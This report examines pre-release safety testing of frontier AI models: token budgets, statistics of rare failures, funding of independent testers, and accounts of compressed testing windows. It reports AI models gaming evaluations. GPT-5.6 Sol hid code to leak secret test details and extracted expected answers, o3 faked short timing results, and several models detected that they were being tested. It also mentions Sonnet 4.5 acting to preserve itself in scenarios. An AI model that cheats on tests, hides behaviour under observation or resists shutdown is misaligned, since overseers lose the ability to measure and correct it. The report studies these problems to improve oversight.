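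Cybersecurity was at the other extreme, with all ten models still improving on the institute's separate tasks at 50 million tokens. So a low token budget is probably adequate for some medical questions but a serious weakness in a test of hacking ability. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, and a skilled attacker might get better results from the same models.

A tester with a deadline has to choose between giving each attempt more tokens and making more attempts. In the worked example, if a bigger token budget made each run last 24 hours instead of four, a three-day window would hold 60 runs instead of 360, and the upper bound would rise from 0.83% to 5%. On some tasks, dividing the tokens among many short attempts is a poor substitute for longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing them helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks such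 as programming, where a model has to keep working in the same computer environment.

### What more days do not cure

The formulas assume that runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario are not. Suppose the 960 runs in the eight-day example consist of 48 scenarios, each repeated 20 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the tester has only 48 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.31%. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

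Repetition is still useful because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting that makes answers least varied. One to three samples per prompt would often miss a failure that rare. But once a tester has repeated a scenario enough to know how the model handles it, another day is better spent writing a new one. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue for longer windows, which give testers time to design tests for the particular model and to fix and rerun faulty ones.

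Even a long test can understate a model's capabilities if it uses an earlier checkpoint. UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first report on the model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one.

That comparison is weak evidence of a difference between the versions, because if both had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Results from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence. The first version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that capability can jump noticeably between versions of the same model. More runs on the first version would have measured that version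 more precisely, but would not have shown what the next one could do.

Extra runs also help little if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. They give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, but its failure rate in ordinary use may be different. Astra's reasoning often mentioned being under evaluation, and METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR argued that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether it has, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

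Finally, a set of tasks can become too easy. AISI expects only six tasks in its cyber suite to take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest to take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Repeating these tasks would confirm that the models can do them, but the tester needs harder tasks to find out where they begin to fail. Without the token limit, AISI can't calculate time horizons for these models.

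### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into several of these problems when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests used for scoring. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

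The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three ways of scoring the cheating attempts have drawbacks. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a figure well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

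METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This approach is reasonable, but the conclusion is less independent than one based on METR's own measurement.

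More days might have helped if METR had used them to repair the tasks, rewrite the instructions and rerun the affected attempts. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. Running the same flawed tasks more often would have narrowed the interval for each treatment, but the three treatments would still have given different results.

### Ways to stretch a short window

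Testers can begin before the final model exists by testing an earlier version as a proxy. This assumes that the proxy and the released version behave alike on the risks in question, and the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggest that this assumption can be wrong. Testers can check for differences by rerunning a small part of the suite on the final model, but a check of ten attempts will detect only a large change.

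Testers can also reuse automated suites they prepared earlier. At the AI Security Institute, such tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Follow-up tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and the most intensive ones can take several weeks.

Testers can prepare only partly in advance, because they can't finalise the prompts and settings until they have the model. A three-day window is barely long enough even for quick tests. Following up only the worrying results of those tests assumes that a dangerous model will show some sign of danger in them. The institute acknowledges that this is an open question and that the quick tests give low confidence about a model's full ability.

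A more ambitious method is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test in which none had occurred. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's Claude models.

Their starting point is that a clean run hides information. Two prompts may both lead to a refusal, even though one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt separately. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer from n prompts is

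1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the same as the formula from the start of the section when all the probabilities are equal. If they differ, a few of the worst prompts often account for much of the risk, so the forecast is based mainly on those prompts.

The method converts each probability, p, into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that among the worst prompts the score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For example, a test with 1,000 prompts shows how bad the worst 1% and the worst 0.1% are. The extended line predicts how bad the worst 0.001% are, which a tester would expect to meet only once in 100,000 prompts.

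To check the method, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This improvement matters because underestimates give false reassurance, but a factor of ten is still a large error when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

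The forecast also assumes that people will use the model with the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which isn't true of attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach. It further assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test and expect it to hold further out. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and the result is hard to check before release.

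Access and time limit the method too. The version that needs the fewest runs reads the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words, which Charnock and colleagues class as a deeper form of access than ordinary querying. Without those probabilities, the tester has to ask for many answers to each prompt. In a smaller experiment, the researchers did this with 10,000 prompts, collecting at least 100 answers to each for most substances. That is feasible for short exchanges, but for the four-hour tasks in the worked example, 100 runs of each of 1,000 scenarios would take more than two years.

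## Money, computing power and staff for independent testing

Longer attempts, more repetitions and new scenarios all cost money, and the main independent testers have very different budgets. Even a well-funded tester can't always buy what it needs, because only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

### Budgets and staff

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay these over several years, so the total is not an annual budget, and it also has to cover research and investigations of AI incidents. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. It was still hiring in the spring of 2026, when it also moved some of its infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs.

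UK AISI is part of DSIT, the British science and technology department, which allotted it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million for each of the following four (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described this as funding to maintain current operations, but a flat sum buys less each year as prices rise. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, that would raise the annual budget by half, to £90 million.

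Not all of this money pays for tests. AISI also does its own research into solutions and says its grant funding is more than £15 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

CAISI received much less, $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for more money, says Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, $1.85 billion, so CAISI's share was about half of one percent. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's resources at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology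 fund.

| CAISI's annual funding | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | FedScoop |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | About $15 million | IFP |
| Pending House bill | $20 million | FedScoop |
| Estimated need for basic tests and standards only | $26 million | IFP |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| Estimated need for all the tasks the government has assigned | $84 million | IFP |
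| Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | Close to $100 million | FedScoop |

The two highest figures are close, but both are rough. IFP estimated the cost of CAISI's tasks after talking to people at evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at UK AISI and similar institutes. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise his bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought it was impossible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

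IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and overheads. At that rate, CAISI's appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". This may work for people who can afford a year or two on government pay, but CAISI would keep losing staff who know its tests.

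### Why developers' spending is a poor yardstick

Developers spend far more than any of these organisations. For example, HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is more than three years of UK AISI's planned core budget, although the credits probably cost the developers less than their face value.

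The ratio between the two budgets is still a poor guide to whether testing is adequate. Developers spend most of their money on chips, training and serving customers, and a model that costs ten times as much to train does not need ten times as many testers. The cost of testing depends on how many models and risks a tester covers, how long the tasks are, and how rare the failures it wants to detect are. The ratio also leaves out the developer's own safety tests.

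IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. That is ten times what IFP thinks CAISI needs for all its tasks, which shows how misleading such ratios can be. Estimating what the tasks cost is a better method, even though some of IFP's assumptions look too low.

### What one evaluation costs

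In IFP's cost model, most of the money goes to people. Engineers have to build the test environments and elicit the AI model's capabilities. After the runs, experts have to read through hundreds of pages of the AI model's reasoning to check whether it solved a task properly, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty.

IFP assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing engineers for other work. This is doubtful for capability tests. METR introduced its expanded set of tasks in January, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve almost everything in it. Tests for other things, such as hidden backdoors in foreign models, may last longer.

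Harder tasks also make human baselines more expensive. A baseline is the performance of people on the same tasks, and without one it's hard to tell what a model's score means. At IFP's rate and 1,800 working hours a year, an expert costs about $194 an hour. One person's attempt at a 20-hour task therefore costs about $3,900, and at a 200-hour task about $39,000. If models become able to do tasks twice as long, each human attempt at those tasks will cost twice as much.

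Testers with confidential access to unreleased models also have to protect that access. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. METR hired security consultants and believes nobody accessed sensitive information. Tests that use classified information also need secure premises. IFP expects CAISI to share the work on chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other departments, which would reduce the number of specialists CAISI has to employ.

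Undisclosed software vulnerabilities can be the most expensive item in a cyber test. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

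That range is one executive's estimate, not a record of purchases. Buying flaws is also only one way to get hard test material. An AI company told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet by itself. That would save the money but expose real systems to the model, and the tester would not know in advance which flaws existed. A purchased flaw avoids both problems, but it loses much of its value as a test once the software's maker publishes a fix.

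The table below estimates the cost of a hypothetical cyber evaluation. It uses IFP's staff costs and Canal's vulnerability prices, and allows 100 million tokens per attempt, the limit in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The assumed token price ranges from $1 to $10 per million because developers charge different rates for text that a model reads, rereads and writes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
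|---|---|---|
| Engineering and running the tests | Six people for four weeks | $162,000 |
| Model use | 200 attempts of 100 million tokens | $20,000 to $200,000 |
| Human baseline | Five experts for 20 hours each | $19,000 |
| Expert grading | One hour for each of 200 transcripts | $39,000 |
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Five | $250,000 to $500,000 |
| Total | | $490,000 to $920,000 |

Without the vulnerabilities, the total is $240,000 to $420,000. The cost of model use varies the most. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 failure rate takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which at this length would cost $300,000 to $3 million.

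IFP's budget for computing looks small. It is set at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year in the $84 million version. That would pay for two to 19 tests with 3,000 such attempts each, and CAISI would have many models and risks to cover. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

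### What money cannot buy

Even a tester who could pay for 3,000 attempts might not be able to run them. According to Axios, outside researchers often get a single endpoint, or connection, to the model's API. The developer limits how much they can send through it and makes them share it with other testers, so they soon reach the cap.

If the endpoint handles 1 million tokens a minute, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens takes at least 100 minutes, and the 200 attempts in the table take 14 days. Four testers sharing the endpoint equally would each need 56 days, far more than the three days to three weeks that named testers usually get. Even with sole use of the endpoint, a tester would need 208 days to rule out a 1-in-1,000 failure. A bigger budget would not shorten any of these times, because they depend on the endpoint's capacity.

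METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. Software like this saves other testers engineering work, but they still have to wait for the model's answers.

The developer can raise the cap, as OpenAI did when it gave Apollo Research high-throughput access to GPT-6 Astra. But it then has to run the model on hardware it could otherwise use for training or for customers. It may also have to prepare a helpful-only version, answer technical questions and collect internal documents. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how their staff used them. METR's budget does not include the work these companies did to provide this.

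Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that limited access, expensive benchmarks and short test windows all result from companies letting testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He is probably right about access, but benchmarks are expensive for other reasons too, since an undisclosed vulnerability would cost just as much if access were compulsory.

### Who pays, and what the payer can influence

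In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses and pays the tester. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

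OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the result removes the most obvious incentive to soften findings, but a tester may still want the next contract. The comparison with credit ratings is an analogy and does not show that any AI tester has softened its findings. Banks also needed a good rating to sell their securities, whereas most developers can currently release a model whatever an outside tester thinks of it. Developers would be more tempted to shop around for a lenient tester if a law required a favourable report.

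Free model credits create a different kind of dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the money, computing power and model access behind a test. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the tester's control, because the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Credits count as only partly under the tester's control, because the provider sets their terms and can end them.

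Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Testers who designed a test but did not control the resources behind it had at most partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. The sample is small and the study relies on published documents, so the finding may not carry over directly to frontier testing, but the distinction between designing a test and being able to run it still applies.

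METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its *Why donate?*, also rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It is not independent of the companies for computing power, however, because it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. There is a good case for making a developer pay to run its own model for a test, but the developer can stop paying.

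Philanthropy gives METR more freedom to choose its own work, but METR has to keep raising money. Its donors include foundations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and people at the trading firm Jane Street, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Because AISI funds METR, the two are not entirely separate sources of evidence, although nothing suggests that this funding has influenced METR's findings.

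Publicly funded testers don't have to raise money or rely on developers' fees, but they are exposed to politics. The American government hired a new CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

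In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House. The White House said the centre had trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department and should be closer to decisions on AI. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and more money would not be a substitute for publishing results.

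### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should pay for testing but have no say in who does it. A law would require them to pay fees into a common fund in advance. Each company's fee would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families it has, how much it changes them and how complex the assessment is. Smaller companies would pay less. A public body would approve the fund's budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

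One organisation would decide which testers are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, choose a tester for each job and pay it. Neither developers nor testers could help govern the administrator, and the administrator would not need to see the findings.

The money would go into five accounts:

- Core verification, for the evaluations themselves.
- A protected reserve for repeating tests, retesting changed systems and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original testers could veto this work.
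- Grants for shared methods, training and new testing organisations.
- Public reporting of combined results.
- Administration and oversight.

Testers would apply for a job by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first check expertise, security and staffing, then compare prices only among the plans that passed. It could also rotate work among qualified testers. A developer could object to a tester because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

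The administrator would pay the tester in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits its final assessment. The administrator would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. To be paid, the tester would have to use certified evaluators and follow its approved plan, documenting and justifying any change.

Tying payment to a plan suits routine tests better than exploration. UK AISI, for example, discovered that many summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing after noticing something odd in the interface. A tester paid this way could still follow up such an observation, but would have to justify the change to the plan or leave the work for the reserve.

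The proposal borrows from two American systems. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires publicly traded companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. The board can take legal action against companies that don't pay.

Compulsory fees fund oversight in both cases, but neither goes as far as the proposed fund. Drug companies still arrange their own trials and public companies still hire their own auditors, while the fees pay for people who check that work. A closer precedent in Kalkar and colleagues' list is the British financial regulator's "skilled person" review, in which the regulator can appoint the reviewer and the firm under review pays. But these reviews are meant for particular cases and would need a lot of adaptation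 to cover every major model.

Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers. If the fund cost as much as IFP's $84 million version of CAISI and five developers shared it equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. That is small compared with the £200 million in credits from two of them. The burden could be heavier for small developers, even with lower fees. Kalkar and colleagues also want businesses that only use AI to contribute eventually. Much of the early money would have to go towards setting up the fund administrator, the body that approves testers and the certification system, none of which exist yet.

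Delay is a more serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If each model needed a call for plans, a committee decision and time for objections, choosing a tester could take up much of that period before testing began. The administrator could avoid this by assigning testers to a model family a year ahead, but a company would then have longer to build a cosy relationship with its tester.

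The fund also couldn't speed up a slow endpoint. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require access as well. They also want it to let testers report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Allowing that finding would be valuable even without a pooled fund, because it gives the developer a reason to raise the rate limit.

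The industry could still gain control over the people meant to oversee it, a problem known as capture. Companies could not choose their testers, but they could lobby over the fees, the rules and the choice of officials, and give the committee technical advice when it drew up requests for plans. Testers could use the rules to keep out competitors. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, so they too have an interest in a larger market for it.

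The government could also put pressure on the fund. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body approving testers may need to be outside government, to protect it from political shifts, budget cuts and limits on salaries. CAISI's recent history supports that advice, but a private body that can charge compulsory fees would still need oversight from a public authority appointed by politicians. The proposal has detailed rules for financial conflicts of interest, but Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts to further research.

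## How schedule pressure changes what is tested: accounts from testers and staff

Day counts and budgets show how much time and money testers had, but not what they dropped as a deadline approached. The evidence for that comes mainly from testers and developers' staff, many of them anonymous, and from a few frank passages in system cards.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The best-known account is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) says the newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers. The sources said they had recently had only days for evaluations that would normally take months. OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4, and testers discovered some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing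 o3, which OpenAI was about to release, complained, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

The newspaper also reported that OpenAI was skipping a demanding kind of test, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, by training models further on specially made data, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, for example, mentions a result from a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none from a newer model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company might be underestimating the worst risks. Outsource Accelerator quotes him as saying that if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment, "the public deserves to know". OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss later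 that year.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the released models. It added that there was no standard requirement to fine-tune models for testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The argument about automation is partly convincing, because software can repeat a known test much faster than people can. Automation helps less with finding problems nobody has thought to look for, which may be what took GPT-4's testers two months. But they probably had few ready-made tools, so their experience may not show how long the same work would take in 2025.

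Some testers of o3 had more than a few days; METR had at least 15. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1–2% of test cases, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one test of how fast its code ran, o3 replaced the timing functions with ones that returned falsely short times.

METR considered its testing time relatively short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple agent software and expected higher scores with more elicitation. METR added that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risk.

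"Months to days" exaggerates the general trend because it compares the longest known test period with some of the shortest. The narrower claim that some people testing o3 had less than a week is much easier to believe.

### What anonymous testers can establish

Fifteen months later, some testers similarly told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or the developers, or say how many testers there were.

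Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher who spoke under his own name, said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. This calls for new kinds of tests, so testers may need more time than they did with older models, yet some say they are getting less.

Testimony is good evidence that something happens but poor evidence of how often. If the Financial Times checked who its eight sources were, their accounts are enough to show that OpenAI gave some testers only days to test, but not that this was typical. People who had enough time had little reason to talk to a reporter, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

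The 2025 account also looks better supported than it is because other articles repeated it. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* both rely on the Financial Times, so they are not separate evidence. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who spoke under his own name but had already left OpenAI. He said that companies had no legal duty to tell the public what their models could do and that they were "all in a rush".

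Testers may be breaking a contract if they speak openly, so anonymity is not a good reason to dismiss the sources. The contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025 make the terms of the agreement confidential. Much of the information a tester receives also stays confidential for two years, and trade secrets for longer. A tester bound by such terms probably couldn't complain publicly about a short testing window without permission, so other testers' silence doesn't mean they were satisfied.

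Anonymous accounts are most useful where outsiders can check them. The o3-mini report did lack fine-tuning results for newer models, for example, and OpenAI acknowledged testing checkpoints. The claim that the process was "reckless" is a judgement, and how much weight it deserves depends on who made it and what they had seen.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

In the clearest documented case, which doesn't depend on anonymous sources, Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in the last two weeks before the model's release. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, meaning no serious pursuit of goals that the developer or users would not want. But the model often said that it seemed to be in an evaluation.

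This made the good behaviour hard to interpret, and rerunning the same scenarios would not have helped. Apollo believed it could learn much more only through substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. It stated in a summary written with Anthropic for the system card that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

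Anthropic's own work shows what a suitable experiment might involve. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and repeated some of their evaluations. They concluded that the model's awareness of testing might modestly reduce its bad behaviour in tests. Without that awareness, they expected it to behave only slightly worse than they had observed, and still substantially better than Claude Opus 4.1. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, so a tester who can only send prompts has to build scenarios that the model can't easily tell from real work.

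UK AISI faced the same problem during its three working days with Opus 4.6, but it published its results with a warning that the model might behave differently outside its simulations. It reported finding no cases in which the model sabotaged safety research, though it noted that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not tested for other kinds of sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation less often than Opus 4.5 did (in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0%), but it was better at identifying which of two conversations was a test (80% correct, compared with 72%).

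Apollo has also published findings under similar conditions. In 58% of cases, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being evaluated. Apollo reported a low rate of deception but warned that this awareness might partly explain it. It later did much the same with GPT-6 Astra after three days of testing. Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 was therefore based on its judgement of that particular set of results rather than a fixed rule about short testing windows.

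The refusal was probably more useful than a clean result with a caveat, because readers tend to overlook the caveat. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. Anthropic listed "external testing" among the sources for that assessment. Apollo says its testing provides no evidence for the claim, so any external support must come from other testers, such as UK AISI, which tested for three days.

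Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without waiting for Apollo to develop the missing experiments. It is unclear from their joint summary whether Apollo asked for more time or Anthropic offered it. Anthropic said it was still interested in working with Apollo and others on the problem.

### Short notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Four months earlier, UK AISI and Apollo had sent Anthropic their first findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 "on fairly short notice", as Anthropic put it. UK AISI described its work on an early snapshot of the model as a preliminary exploration.

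The institute found that the snapshot acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did. It cautioned that the absolute numbers did not indicate how often the model would do so in normal use, and it had taken only initial steps to check whether the result depended on details of its scenarios.

UK AISI built these tests on an evaluation tool and a scenario that Anthropic had developed. That was a sensible way to save time, and the institute might have done it even with more time. But if Anthropic's tools miss a problem, an outside test based on them may miss it too, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to invite outside testers.

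### What testers and developers cut

These accounts give some idea of which kinds of work suffer, but none records the order in which anyone dropped parts of a test.

| Work that suffers | Best evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| New tests | Apollo did not develop the experiments it needed for Opus 4.6 | Strong, but one case |
| Elicitation | METR used only simple agent software with o3 | Strong, but one case |
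| Retesting the final checkpoint | UK AISI and Apollo reported on early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 | Strong that it happens; less clear how much it matters |
| Review of results | Anthropic relied on Opus 4.6 to help analyse its own tests under time pressure | Good for one developer's internal tests |
| Large or long evaluations | Researchers told Axios that usage caps prevent them | Weak on deadlines, because caps and cost also play a part |
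| Repeated runs | Follows from the same caps | Weak; nobody says how many runs they dropped |

Developers and testers sometimes check whether findings from an early snapshot also apply to the final model. For the behaviour the testers had studied, Anthropic found no significant differences between the Sonnet 4.5 snapshots it had shared and the released model. UK AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 appeared representative of the final model.

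Studies with human participants are harder to repeat. Because they take longer, Anthropic ran its expert red-teaming and its trials with biologists on an earlier version of Opus 4.6. It relied on automated tests to confirm that this version was about as capable as the final one. But Anthropic said that its automated biology tests for the higher danger level were largely saturated. If both versions score close to the maximum, the tests may not reveal a difference between them.

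One of these trials also shows how a test's length can affect a comparison between models. Anthropic asked experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus and counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18.

| Model the experts used | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

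The experts made fewer errors when they had more time, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the trial conditions might explain some of it. All three results were far above 1.8 failures, the level that would have concerned Anthropic most, so its conclusion didn't depend on the cause of the difference. There is no sign that a release deadline determined the length of the trials.

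Anthropic reported that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use this work to distort the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That argument is somewhat circular if the model helped to produce the evidence. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

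The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable model. A day earlier, in the first part of *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi had complained that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. These are one blogger's opinions, but Anthropic's own account supports part of them. Its tests no longer ruled out that the model had reached the danger level for automating AI research, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher with the tools available then or soon after.

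### Why developers and testers accept short windows

The Financial Times' sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. They said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek's added to the pressure. When leading developers release a model every two months or so, a three-week delay takes up a large part of the time before the next release. The developer suffers most of the harm from a delay, but other people get much of the benefit if testers find a dangerous flaw.

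Developers' safety frameworks, their published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, could counter this pressure, but some include exceptions for competition. Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That gave it less reason under the framework to test for them.

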